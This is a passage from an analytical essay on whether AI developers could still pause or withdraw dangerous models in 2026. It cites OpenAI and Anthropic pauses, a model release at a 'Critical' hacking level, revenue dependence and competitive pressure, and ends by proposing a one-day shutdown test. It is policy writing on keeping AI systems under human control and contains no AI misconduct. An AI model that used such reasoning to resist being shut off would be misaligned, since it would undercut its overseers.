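| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | No |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | No |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | Apparently not |
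| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | No |

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Both companies had strong rivals and a lot of money at stake, yet they stopped work within weeks of a warning. OpenAI's pause does not seem to have deterred its investors. On 29 September Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

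But almost everything they stopped was unreleased. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost future sales and its customers missed out on a better model, but these were all forgone benefits. No insurer had dismissed its clerks because of the model, so there was no excess exit cost. The September pause may have disrupted OpenAI's own staff, who use AI agents in their research, but they could presumably fall back on older models.

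OpenAI was less cautious about the model it was ready to sell. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the first of its models to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It took some care by keeping the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users, but it could have held the model back instead.

Withdrawing products already in use would be far more expensive. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. If that is right, switching off everything it sells would cost the company almost $6 billion a month, and its customers would lose money too.

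The few withdrawals of AI products in use are weak evidence about whether dependence would stop people from shutting off a dangerous system. Customers had barely started using Fable 5 when the government suspended it, and OpenAI's reasons for removing GPT-4o in August 2025 were not about safety. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude after ordering its removal is closer to what we would expect if dependence made systems hard to shut off, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not over a dangerous fault.

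A company's willingness to pause also depends on its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. A company that delays an unreleased model can often catch up, but one that withdrew a popular product while its competitors kept theirs available would risk losing its customers for good.

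So stopping a system was still practical in 2026, at least before release. That makes testing before release especially valuable, because a developer can act on the results before anyone has cut staff or forgotten how to do the work. But some faults appear only after millions of people have used a system, and nobody seems to have withdrawn an AI model for safety reasons after customers had relied on it for years and when there was no good replacement. A developer could learn something about how hard that would be by announcing a one-day shutdown of a widely used model and recording which customers asked for an exemption.
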